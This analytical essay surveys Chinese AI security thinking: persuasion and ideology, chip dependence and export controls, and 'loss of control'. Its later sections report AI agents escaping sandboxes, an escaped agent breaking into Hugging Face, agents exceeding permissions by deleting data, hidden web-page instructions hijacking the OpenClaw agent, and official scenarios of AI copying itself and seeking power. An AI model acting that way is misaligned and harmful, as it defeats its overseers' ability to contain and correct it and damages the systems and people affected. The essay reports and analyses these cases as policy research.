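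Some results are less dramatic. In an experiment on immigration with 5,198 participants, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that a chatbot's persuasive effect was still measurable five weeks later but was no larger than that of a video of a human advocate. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025), which examines DeepSeek for anti-American bias, cites a 2024 study in which five exchanges with ChatGPT shifted undecided American voters' declared support by 3.9 percentage points. Fear of the other country's models therefore exists in both China and the United States.

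Knowing where a model comes from may offer little protection against its influence. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that a "Chinese" label didn't make AI noticeably less persuasive to Americans. However, the conversations were short and avoided subjects on which American and Chinese interests openly conflict, such as Taiwan and trade. The researchers also ran no matching experiment in China, where users might be more or less suspicious of an American model.

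These experiments are much better evidence for deliberate persuasion than for the other mechanisms. In both of Hackenburg's studies, researchers instructed the AI to persuade people, whereas the argument about training data concerns a model that shifts opinions without anyone asking it to. The experiments didn't test recommendation systems or forged videos. They also measured responses to particular policies, candidates or causes, and someone can change their mind about immigration without rejecting the political system.

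AI's influence on public opinion also depends on whether people talk to it. Researchers paid the petition study's participants to do so, and Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues warn that it may be hard to get such attention elsewhere. According to China Media Project, companies in China must register a model with the internet regulator and meet its standards before they can legally launch it. People in China who use a legally launched chatbot are therefore talking to a model the state has already checked.

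### Protecting the public or protecting the Party

*ChatGPT as a security threat*, by Zeng, connects the fear for ideology with regulation, describing China's measures on generative AI as a response to ChatGPT meant to preserve domestic stability. Critics see these measures as censorship. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, notes that the 2023 rules require providers and users to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion or damages the national image. In practice, Wang writes, developers have to keep politically sensitive material out of training data and block forbidden answers.

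China Media Project makes the same objection to a standard published in March 2025. The standard requires developers to test models with at least 2,000 questions and lists 31 risks, starting with violations of core socialist values. One of the main drafting bodies helped write a set of sample questions that treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and public art as a possible form of terrorism.

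The researchers also asked Chinese models in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from DeepSeek and the Chinese company Zhipu named none and instead described the government's efforts to protect minority cultures, while Alibaba's model recommended some programmes along with official ones. A useful answer posed no danger to the person asking, so it is hard to see how withholding it made that person safer.

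The critics have a weaker case against measures to counter forged videos or covert foreign accounts, because citizens have their own reasons to avoid being deceived. Democratic governments study these dangers too. For example, researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute worked on both of Hackenburg's experiments.

Zhang and Xu's article contains an answer to these critics, although it isn't written as a reply. They argue that people can live and work in peace only if the political system is secure. They cite John Locke to argue that governments depend on the consent of the governed, which manipulation can weaken. They also say that AI should protect people's legitimate rights, that officials should not exceed their powers, and that the government should reduce the social conflicts and hardships that make political risks worse. Their last point is persuasive because they accept that discontent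 can have real causes.

Their argument from consent is less convincing. They define a government's legitimacy as its ability to create and maintain the belief that the existing political system suits society best. By that definition, a government that keeps people from hearing objections could be as legitimate as one that persuades them. Locke's idea of consent seems to require more, at least that people know what they could object to.

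Yang offers a different defence, arguing that companies already choose what people see based on profit, so leaving them alone wouldn't produce neutral information. Yang wants users and workers to help design AI systems, an idea from the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, but also wants official ideology to be the main standard for selecting training data. Yang doesn't say which should take priority if users ask for material that official ideology excludes.

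In *推荐算法影响下主流意识形态传播的挑战及应对策略* (roughly, "Challenges of Spreading Mainstream Ideology under Recommendation Algorithms"), Jiang Junming (2024) of Jiangsu University quotes Xi as saying that controlling the leading role in online ideology means guarding the country's sovereignty and political power. Critics and officials thus largely agree that these policies protect the Party's rule, but they disagree about whether the public needs that protection as well.

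## Dependence on foreign technology as an AI security risk

The threats to ideology come from people in China using AI. Other Chinese writers, including Yang Xiaoguang and Chen Kaihua, fear that the country won't have enough of it. The white paper claims that not developing is the greatest insecurity, which for AI means that the gravest risk is not having the technology.

The argument combines two dangers, lacking advanced AI and having AI that relies on foreign suppliers who can cut off access. Buying American chips reduces the first danger but increases the second, so a government has to decide which it fears more.

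### A Party handbook on technology

The Party's study outline of the holistic doctrine, published in April 2022, includes an official version of the argument. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Safeguard Technological Security* (2025) translates the outline's section on technology into English. The center, an American non-profit project, names the Office of the Central National Security Commission as the author. *A Policymaker's Guide to China's Technology Security Strategy* (2025), by the translator, Emily Jin, loosely describes the outline as Xi Jinping's own treatise. The outline often quotes Xi, but a Party office wrote it to tell officials what to think, so it has more authority than a scholar's article and leaves less room for doubt.

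The office's reasoning has four steps:

1. Technological strength decides how power is divided among countries. Backward technology was one of the root causes of China's defeats in modern times.
2. A new technological revolution has begun, and countries are competing for the lead more fiercely than ever.
3. Countries that have a core technology won't hand it over. Such technologies "cannot be bargained, bought, or begged for".
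4. Only a country that holds them itself can guarantee its economy, its defence and its security in other fields.

The third step is the weakest. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold $2.4 billion worth of them to China in a single quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Chinese companies can buy core technology, but they can't count on buying it next year. That uncertainty is a good reason to look for alternatives, but it doesn't show that China has to make everything itself, because stockpiles or a second foreign supplier might also help.

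The office's list of chokepoint technologies includes high-end chips, industrial software, crop seeds and scientific instruments. The Chinese term, *qiabozi*, refers to squeezing someone's neck, and it describes a technology that a foreign state can withhold to stop Chinese progress. AI is not on the list, and the office does not call a lack of AI the gravest risk. It later describes AI as a frontier where China should take the lead and, along with gene editing and self-driving cars, as a field that needs early warning of risks and faster legislation.

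The office uses "self-reliant and controllable" in its industrial sense throughout. It even applies the phrase to people, calling for China to make its supply of talent more self-reliant and controllable. It also rejects isolation, arguing that this would be most harmful to a country under blockade.

In Chinese, the office writes that China's capacity for original innovation is still not strong. The English translation softens this admission by saying that the country's innovation capabilities "began at a very weak starting point", which moves the weakness into the past.

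The center's glossary describes a 2016 government plan to build up national research and industry in high-end general-purpose chips by 2020, yet high-end chips were still on the office's urgent list in 2022. The glossary also cites economists who found that state money goes mainly to sectors where Chinese firms are already competitive or soon could be. Those may not be the sectors where a foreign government could do the most damage.

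### The Politburo session of April 2025

Xi used much of the same vocabulary at the Politburo's study session on AI on 25 April 2025. According to the official summary, which a Hebei vocational college (2025) reprinted in its bulletin, he admitted that China has weaknesses in basic theory and key core technologies and must "face the gap". He called on the country to concentrate its strength on high-end chips and basic software, and to build a "self-reliant and controllable" system of AI hardware and software that work together.

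A few paragraphs later, Xi said China must ensure that AI is "safe, reliable and controllable". He used *kekong* in both its senses in one speech, but the summary doesn't connect the two. Three of its six paragraphs on Xi's remarks are about developing and applying AI, and one is about risk.

Scholars were already using this language before Xi's April 2025 speech. Yang Miaoxin, Zhang Shenglan and Li Qing (2024), of Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, wrote that China's AI policy aims at a "self-reliant, controllable, safe and reliable" industrial chain. Scholars who used the phrase after the speech could have been following Xi or an older convention, so the wording alone is poor evidence that the speech changed anyone's mind. In December 2025, CICIR's Li Yan made a related case in different terms, citing the progress of Chinese models under chip restrictions as a reason for patience.

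### How a shortage spreads

Yang and Zhang, who were doctoral students, and Li, a professor, wrote *大国博弈背景下人工智能对全球产业链安全的影响与治理* (roughly, "AI's Effect on the Security of Global Industrial Chains amid Great-Power Competition"). They define a secure industrial chain as one that keeps working and developing through outside shocks such as trade wars, disasters and epidemics. AI depends on computing power, data and algorithms, and they argue that a powerful state can disrupt other countries' industries by controlling any of the three.

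The scholars are most concrete about dependence on foreign computing power. They write that a few developed countries hold more than half of the world's high-performance computing resources. Companies elsewhere need these resources for drug research, self-driving cars and weather forecasts, and so depend on foreign suppliers. A supplier's government can then restrict exports, set technical standards that exclude others or make technology transfer harder. In the scholars' account, any of these steps stops production in the dependent country and harms its customers further along the supply chain.

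The numbers are less reliable. The three scholars report that China is short of about 120 million servers a year, 80 per cent of the global shortfall. The 120 million figure can't be right, because manufacturers worldwide sell only somewhat over ten million servers in a typical year.

Yang, Zhang and Li count at least 92 rules in 39 countries that require companies to store data within the country, and they report that limits on cross-border data flows lower productivity by about 20 per cent and raise running costs by about 15 per cent. For instance, a drug company that can't combine research data from several countries takes longer to develop a medicine. Yang, Zhang and Li blame strict European and American regulation but don't discuss China's own rules on keeping data in the country.

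On algorithms, some Chinese national security scholars cite a count of leading AI models from 2023, in which 61 came from the United States, 21 from the European Union and 15 from China. They argue that countries relying on the leading country's algorithms could lose access to them. Factories that use different generations of software may also become incompatible, and the leading country can write rules that keep the most profitable work for itself.

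The comparison with chips is only partly convincing. A foreign government can stop the next shipment of chips, but it can't take back an open model that a company has already downloaded. Chinese developers also publish many open models, so dependence on foreign algorithms is easier to escape than dependence on foreign chips.

Yang, Zhang and Li also warn that if every country builds its own "self-reliant and controllable" computing system, the world will end up with duplicate factories, excess capacity and incompatible standards. Their remedies are all international: a platform for sharing computing power, help for developing countries, a court for disputes over data and a United Nations committee on algorithms. They don't explain why a country that gains from withholding computing power would agree to share it.

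### The American chip restrictions

US restrictions on advanced chips are the main real-world example of what these scholars fear. Jin traces China's alarm to US export controls on the telecommunications company ZTE in 2018. Broader controls on semiconductors followed in 2022 and 2023, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own.

The United States keeps its most advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series, from Chinese buyers. It confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that sellers need a licence even if the buyer is a foreign subsidiary of a company headquartered in China (Tech Times, *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole*, 2026). The United States and its allies also restrict the machines that make chips. Since August 2024, the Dutch company ASML has needed a licence even to service some of the machines it had already sold to China. In November 2026, the Trump administration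 moved to block Chinese companies from using the latest chips remotely in other countries' data centres (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

Training a leading model takes a great many fast chips working together. A laboratory with fewer or slower chips can still work, but it has to train a smaller model, take longer or serve fewer users. The restrictions on chipmaking machines make it harder for China to produce a substitute. Chinese companies had got around the ban on buying chips by renting them abroad, which the latest American measure is meant to stop.

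One possible substitute is an older foreign chip. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that the United States halted exports of AI chips to China in April 2025 and three months later let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed to fit the American limits. In January 2026, the US government began considering sales of the more powerful H200 case by case. By 11 May, it had approved the sale of 879,868 chips of this class to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to sell.

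Few of these chips reached China. In July, an American official said that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). This was partly because Beijing licenses H200 imports case by case. The first deliveries came only in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By mid-November, Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, although it still had American approval.

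Chinese officials appear to worry more about depending on foreign chips than about having too few. Beijing has used import licences to limit purchases of Nvidia's H200, and it seems willing to have less computing power now so that China's own chipmakers can find customers and the country depends less on Nvidia later. This policy is hard to reconcile with the idea that lacking AI is the gravest risk, since a government that believed this would have let in every H200 it could get.

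### Chinese chips and models in late 2026

The other substitute is Chinese chips, of which Huawei's Ascend series is the best known. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said in September that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Huawei and its Chinese competitor Cambricon to gain the most as buyers move away from American suppliers.

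These figures are weaker evidence of success than they look. When two governments restrict the main foreign product, domestic companies will gain market share whether or not their chips are as good. Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that Huawei had run out of that chip by August and that domestic chips still couldn't fully replace the H200. China has therefore reduced its dependence on foreign chips considerably, but the shortage continues.

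Chinese models have done better than one might expect from the chips available to their developers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the American controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, but reports that Chinese companies are finding ways to narrow the gap and winning foreign users with lower prices. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max each have more than 2 trillion parameters.

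Critics of the restrictions can point out that China built strong models anyway, and supporters can reply that it would have built stronger ones with better chips.

### Building fast and being careful

Wanting to escape dependence gives China a reason to train and release models quickly, which makes the conflict between development and security harder to avoid. The Commission's office asks officials to combine innovation with risk prevention and to apply ethical standards at every stage of research, but it doesn't say whether innovation or risk prevention should come first. Xi also calls for both in his speech. In October 2026, after Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, the commerce ministry replied that China places "equal emphasis on development and security" (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

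Yang, Zhang and Li mention technology that escapes control only when summarising earlier research, because the shocks they study come from other countries' policies. The international ethical standards they call for could slow developers down, but they present the standards as a way to keep trade stable.

China's handling of the H200 shows that officials will accept slower progress to keep supply secure. None of these scholars suggests how long a delay would be acceptable for a safety test.

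The chip restrictions could also reduce safety testing. Developers need computing power to test a model as well as to train it, since a thorough test may mean running the model thousands of times in simulated emergencies. A laboratory that barely has enough chips to keep up with its rivals may cut back on testing first. If so, the restrictions could result in Chinese models that are nearly as capable as American ones but less well tested. Yang, Zhang and Li don't draw this conclusion, but it follows quite naturally from what they write about computing power.

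The reply is that testing usually takes far less computing power than training, so a company that can train a model with 2 trillion parameters has enough to test it. Researchers in China have also run substantial tests under the restrictions, including the simulated crises in *Nuclear Deployed* and Shanghai AI Lab's study of agents that copy themselves. More chips wouldn't necessarily lead to more testing either, because a company racing its competitors might use them all to train a bigger model.

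The argument is stronger for AI agents that work for hours or days, since every test is long and expensive, and for universities and other outside testers, who don't have a large company's chips. Exempting chips for safety research would answer it in principle, but an exporter couldn't easily check that the buyer wasn't using them for training.

### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed restricting exports of its own AI. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an announcement by the ministries of commerce and of science and technology, would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November. Exporters had to begin registering immediately when they sold the listed technologies or licensed them overseas, and must do so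 until the final catalogue takes effect.

The table combines details from Chan's report, Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), and the commerce ministry's explanation in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026).

| Proposed treatment | Examples in AI |
|---|---|
| Ban | technology for writing and mutating malicious code with AI; core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data; agents for defence, core government work and critical infrastructure |
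| Licence | models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities; AI that helps find software flaws; designs for some AI chips and memory |
| Automatic licence | open-source releases; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad; sending chip designs abroad for manufacture |
| No control | technology already in the public domain; use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface |

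The rules would restrict much less than their 2-trillion-parameter threshold suggests. Foreigners could keep using the largest Chinese models online, and a company that wanted to publish one openly would get its licence automatically. A company would need ordinary permission mainly to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers. DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a social media account linked to state television, cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

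The automatic licence for chip designs suggests that Chinese companies still need foreign factories to make some of their chips, so Beijing can't treat those designs only as secrets to keep in China.

The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the 2022 handbook, in which the Commission's office wrote that countries shouldn't use technology to restrict or contain one another. But the office also called there for the state to manage transfers abroad of intellectual property that affects national security. China objected to export controls mainly as a buyer of technology, and it now has technology of its own worth withholding. The commerce ministry says that China's controls aren't directed at any particular country. Cui Fan, an economist quoted in Global Times, says that the United States, the European Union, Japan and others all manage technology exports, and that China needs to stop foreigners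 from "cherry-picking" its best work.

The ministry gives safety as one of its reasons. It wants to keep AI under human control and to stop criminals or hostile groups from obtaining tools that could attack power grids, armies or government systems. For malicious code, keeping the technology in China serves both competition and safety. But an export rule applies only at the border, so it wouldn't require a Chinese company to test such a system, limit its use inside China or switch it off if it went wrong.

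## Loss of control in Chinese security writing

An AI system can endanger a country if the people who run it can no longer direct it, even if no foreign supplier, spy or criminal is involved. Most of the Chinese security scholars who discussed this possibility in 2025 and 2026 considered it a threat, but few ranked it first. They used the same word, *shikong* ("loss of control"), for several different dangers.

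### The Tsinghua glossary

Li Qiang, a scholar of military law (not the Chinese premier of the same name), found no settled Chinese definition of loss of control in AI. He wrote the entry on the term for a glossary that the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University published in December 2025.

Chinese writers usually treat loss of control as the opposite of control, so Li Qiang first defined control as keeping something within bounds, which requires people to assess it accurately and correct it as it runs. Loss of control can therefore mean that the machine stops doing what people want or that people lose the ability to steer it.

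The two failures can occur separately. A delivery robot that takes a wrong turn isn't doing what its owner wants, but the owner can still pick it up. A share-trading program may do exactly what its owner wants, but so fast that nobody could step in if something changed.

Li Qiang proposes defining AI as out of control if it doesn't pursue the goals people intended, or if people can't effectively supervise it and intervene. By this definition, a chatbot that invents a court case is out of control, even though the user can close the window. The definition is therefore too broad to help officials identify emergencies.

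The entry also records two narrower uses. "Behavioural" loss of control, from a white paper on AI agents, means that an agent leaves its planned course with unpredictable physical results, for example because its objective didn't match what people wanted. In the other use, from TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, the authorities lose control of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons when terrorists get it from a model. This can happen without anyone losing control of the model, which may be following the terrorists' instructions perfectly.

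Li Qiang then borrows two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it funds, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its operations. It has "effective control" only if it is proved to have ordered the particular act. A company that builds and runs an AI agent would usually pass the first test but often fail the second, because people use agents to avoid having to order every step. Both tests are more useful for deciding who should answer for the damage than for showing whether anyone could have prevented it.

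### Three claims that share a word

Much of the confusion goes away if three claims are kept apart:

- **An agent exceeds its permissions.** Someone asks it to tidy an inbox and it deletes the archive. The owner can usually still switch it off.
- **A weapon acts without an order.** A drone picks a target and fires, or a command system moves so fast that officers only approve what it has already set in motion.
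- **A system resists all human correction.** It hides what it is doing, copies itself or gains resources until nobody can stop it.

The agent that deleted the archive may only have misread its instructions, so the deletion alone doesn't show that it deliberately disobeyed them. Nor does killing without an order show that a weapon is intelligent, since a landmine does this with no intelligence.

The remedies differ too. Narrow permissions and good records help with the agent, and military rules and crisis hotlines help with the weapon. People would have to act before a system became able to resist correction, since by definition they couldn't correct it afterwards. Weng Chunlu's "AI Chernobyl" conflates the first claim with the third, while Fang Binxing's "safety hoop" would restrain a machine from outside, on the assumption that the machine can't break it.

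### Li Yan's two dangers

Li Yan of CICIR discussed loss of control in a 2025 interview about technological competition between China and the United States. According to AI Safety in China, Li warned that AI and other digital technologies would bring "unprecedented uncertainty to the world" and named two global risks. One is that people lose control of advanced self-learning systems, a danger that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has compared to pandemics. The other is that great powers misjudge each other. Uncertainty about technology makes such misjudgments more likely, and without good crisis management they could lead to a confrontation that neither side can stop.

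The two dangers can reinforce each other. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in one country and damages a power grid in another. The second government sees an attack on its grid and has little time to find out whether anyone ordered it. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent. Her warning appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays by five Chinese scholars.

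Much of Li Yan's interview criticises Washington. She says the United States has included cognitive warfare in its military planning since 2015, loosens regulation at home and shares technology with a small bloc of allies. In her account, China responds with self-reliance, openness and supervision of risks. Her warning about uncontrolled AI adds little to her case against the United States, since a self-learning system could just as well escape from a Chinese laboratory. That is a reason not to dismiss the warning as one more complaint about a rival.

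Li Yan lists loss of control among the great dangers, but Concordia AI's summary doesn't explain how it would happen, and the only remedy it mentions is a shared search for balance between security and development. Her second danger has a clearer remedy, crisis management, which diplomats already know how to negotiate.

### Why one think tank ranked it low

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the research institute under the industry ministry, took a cooler view in a 58-page report of November 2025. As AI Safety in China explains, CAICT proposed ranking AI risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology:

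| Priority | Kind of risk |
|---|---|
| High | severe and likely harms that current systems already cause |
| Medium | data leaks from chatbots in certain industries: less severe, but likely, and the technology is mature |
| Medium to low | self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-like abilities: very severe, but unlikely soon, and the technology is immature |
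| Low | for example, uses still at the trial stage |

CAICT's low ranking of loss of control makes sense for an agency with a limited budget. Inspectors can test chatbots for leaks now, but the machines that might escape human control don't exist. CAICT still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

The result depends heavily on how the three measures are combined. Suppose a typical data leak does one unit of harm and there are 100 leaks a year, for a total of 100 units. If a catastrophe would do a million units of harm and has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, its expected harm is 1,000 units a year, ten times as much. These numbers are invented, but since nobody knows the real ones, nobody can be sure that the risk belongs near the bottom, where CAICT places it.

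Technological maturity is the more questionable measure. CAICT treats immature technologies as less urgent, but safeguards for them may take the longest to develop. If engineers need five years to learn how to restrain a new kind of system, they have to start well before anyone builds it.

The institute's testing largely followed its priorities. It published results on a present danger, misuse, finding that people without expertise obtained working attack code from 15 open coding models in 32.7 per cent of attempts. In February 2026, CAICT added self-awareness, deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, according to another issue of AI Safety in China, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these subjects.

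The "unlikely soon" view also became harder to defend during 2026. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in July, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the sandbox (a closed test environment) in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. These cases show that current systems can get past barriers their testers expected to hold, though neither case amounts to AI that nobody can stop.

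### Dong Ting and the politics of the "greatest risk"

Dong Ting, a fellow at CISS, doubts that anyone can rank AI's dangers neutrally. Dong (2025) begins *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* by asking why, if AI threatens human survival, the threat doesn't unite rival countries. Their experts agree at conferences that AI threatens everyone, and then the countries go back to competing.

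Her answer is that defining the risk has itself become part of the competition. Nuclear weapons have a measurable blast, radiation and fallout. With AI, nobody can convince everyone else that the greatest danger is unemployment, discrimination, a takeover by superintelligent machines or something nobody has thought of yet. Governments and companies can therefore emphasise the dangers that suit them:

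- The United States talks about existential risks from "frontier models", which makes its own technology companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it.
- Europe talks about ethics and trust, where it can build on its experience with data protection.
- China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance.

Dong thinks this reverses the proper order, because people first construct a story about risk and then look for technical threats that fit it.

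This analysis explains a good deal about why talks fail, and Dong is fairer than Li Yan because she also applies it to China. But a warning can be true even if the person giving it stands to gain from it, and Dong largely accepts this. She writes that "acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality" and wants technical research, contingency plans and safeguards however people define the risk.

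Her proposal for international rules is more open to criticism. She thinks a single global agreement is neither achievable nor necessary, and prefers "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries try different approaches and learn from the results. That could work well for biased hiring software, because a bad rule would mainly hurt people in the country that chose it, and lawmakers could change it. But it would work badly for a system that can copy itself onto foreign computers, because one country's bad rule would hurt other countries too.

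### Su Ruolin and Jia Kai against the nuclear comparison

Many people who fear uncontrollable AI compare it to nuclear weapons. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio has argued for restricting the spread of advanced AI the way governments restrict nuclear technology. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison looked to nuclear arms control for ways to prevent an AI arms race. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

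Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue against all of them in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly, "Getting Past the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"). They identify two errors.

They call the first the "disruptive technology" error. People group AI with nuclear technology because each stood out from the other technologies of its day, but two exceptions needn't resemble each other. Su and Jia see three main differences:

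1. Scientists developed nuclear technology in secret, tightly managed laboratories, for a limited range of uses. AI depends much more on open research and becomes valuable by spreading, which makes it more like solar power.
2. Nuclear regulators know what the danger is but not always where it is. With AI, regulators and companies alike are in "common ignorance" of both.
3. Nuclear technology needs one strong central authority, whereas many different bodies and rules already govern AI.

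The second is the "Cold War" error, which treats competition between China and the United States as a repeat of the Soviet-American contest. Su and Jia reply that today's two powers depend on each other economically and that other countries matter more than they did then. They think the comparison makes an arms race more likely because it presents AI as a contest that one side must win. Countries that remember how the Non-Proliferation Treaty limited latecomers might also rush to develop AI before similar rules take effect.

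Su and Jia worry about securitisation, in something close to the Copenhagen School's sense. They argue that once people think of AI as a kind of bomb, the public accepts secrecy, turns against open models and gives AI money that other promising technologies need. Some people make the comparison by mistake, but Su and Jia say that American hawks make it on purpose. They recommend less frightening comparisons, such as electricity, the internet, food safety and polyethylene, and advise against centring every discussion on superintelligence or doomsday.

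Su and Jia are right that inspectors can't search the world's laptops for an algorithm the way they search factories for enriched uranium. But training a leading model requires chips that governments can restrict, which makes it more like enriching uranium than Su and Jia allow. They cite DeepSeek's open models as proof that restricting technology doesn't work, but Chinese laboratories were still short of chips in 2026.

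Their idea of common ignorance also weakens their call for calm, because nobody can know that a risk is small without knowing what it is. They answer that uncertainty is normal in international security and that frightened governments make bad policy. This is reasonable advice about tone, but it gives a regulator little help in deciding what to do about a model that has just broken out of its test environment.

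Most of Su and Jia's argument concerns how to govern AI rather than how dangerous it is. Someone could accept all three differences they see between AI and nuclear technology and still fear a system that resists correction. The first difference would make such a system more dangerous, since nobody can recall copies that have already spread. Su and Jia don't deny that AI carries serious risks, and one of their objections to nuclear-style rules is that such rules would fit AI so poorly that they might not cover the worst risks.

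### The scenario in the official Framework

In September 2024, a year before CISS published its glossary, TC260 wrote in the first version of the Framework that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. The Straits Times calls this China's first explicit scenario of its kind.

In version 2.0, a year later, TC260 added that the change could come as a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence. It also made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. An appendix recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages, and that operators have "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

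Chinese experts noticed the change. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates. China Daily quotes Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who saw a "major leap" from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

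It is less clear how much the scenario matters to regulators. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and point out that control of politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding rules on AI. They also think the Party's fear of AI escaping human control is partly a fear of it escaping the Party's control. The two fears can lead to different policies, because a model that criticises the government when a user asks it to is under human control but not under the Party's.

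Self-awareness is also a poor warning sign, because there is no agreed test for it. Inspectors would do better to look for self-copying, since a program could copy itself and acquire computing power without being self-aware, as computer worms have done for decades.

Xi Jinping gave the general principle more weight in July 2026, when he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". He also asked the authorities to watch AI's intrinsic and derivative risks. His call for human control would cover all three claims, so it doesn't show which of them worries him.

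### Agents that exceed their permissions

Chinese agencies have taken the most action on AI agents. They were responding to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's computer and accounts and that spread quickly in China in early 2026. Chinese users call running it "raising lobsters".

The industry ministry issued a warning through its database of software flaws on 5 February. In mid-March, CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, listed more specific dangers. A web page could contain hidden instructions that trick the agent into leaking data, a plugin could be malicious, or the agent could misunderstand what its user wanted. About a week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the phrase soon had more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.

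Only one of CNCERT's examples, the misunderstanding, is a loss of control without an attacker. Concordia AI singles out one danger from the ministry's manual, that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. The ministry seems to have worried largely about what others could do with OpenClaw, even though it acts by itself.

*China Accelerates AI Agent Governance amid Emerging Security Risks* (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2026) describes guidelines on AI agents that the Cyberspace Administration and two other agencies issued on 8 May. The guidelines stress "safety and controllability" and list "operational loss of control" as a risk, along with data poisoning and software flaws. Developers have to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing an agent's improper actions, and users should keep the final say over its decisions.

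The last requirement is hard to apply literally. If an agent takes a thousand small steps an hour and its owner must approve each one, the owner might as well do the work. If the owner approves everything without looking, the owner doesn't really have the final say. A workable rule would require approval only for steps that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions.

TC260 published a 90-page report on agents in the spring. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* says the report describes 11 threats, most of them practical, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between agents. The report also includes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI reads as a sign of some concern about losing human control.

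In July, the standards authorities then went beyond guidance and ordered work to begin on a mandatory national standard for the security of agents, according to *网信产业动态周报* ("Cyber and Information Industry Weekly"), a bulletin from a national research centre for the security of industrial control systems.

The bulletin's previous issue used *shikong*, in quotation marks, in its headline about the OpenAI model that had broken into Hugging Face. That case is more serious than deleting an archive, because the model overcame a barrier built to contain it. But people could still detect and study the intrusion, as Hugging Face did with the help of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2.

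By September, the Cyberspace Administration had named five AI risks at a press conference for National Cybersecurity Week. According to *China Outlines Five Major AI Security Risks and Agent-Based Threat Escalation*, they include loss of control when advanced models escape their sandboxes. The regulator flagged both loss of control and biological risks, according to a 10 September headline in AI Safety in China. The official example of loss of control in 2024 had been a self-aware machine of the future, but two years later it was something that had already happened.

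### Weapons that act without orders

Many scholars of international relations treat loss of control as mainly a military problem. Qi Haotian of Peking University gives the fullest account, in the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues. Qi describes how the danger grows with the scale of the decision.

A single drone or sensor that malfunctions does limited damage, although the incident could still escalate. At the campaign level, AI combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. Qi fears that fighting could then move too fast for them to control, or that the system could "seduce" them into escalating. At the highest level, AI might help one country find the other's nuclear forces. A government that expected to lose its missiles in a first strike would be tempted to use them early.

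None of these cases requires the machine to rebel. Qi's most useful point is that having a human make the launch decision isn't enough, because AI may be used at many earlier stages. A president might personally decide whether to launch, but base that decision on a warning that software produced and advisers had no time to check.

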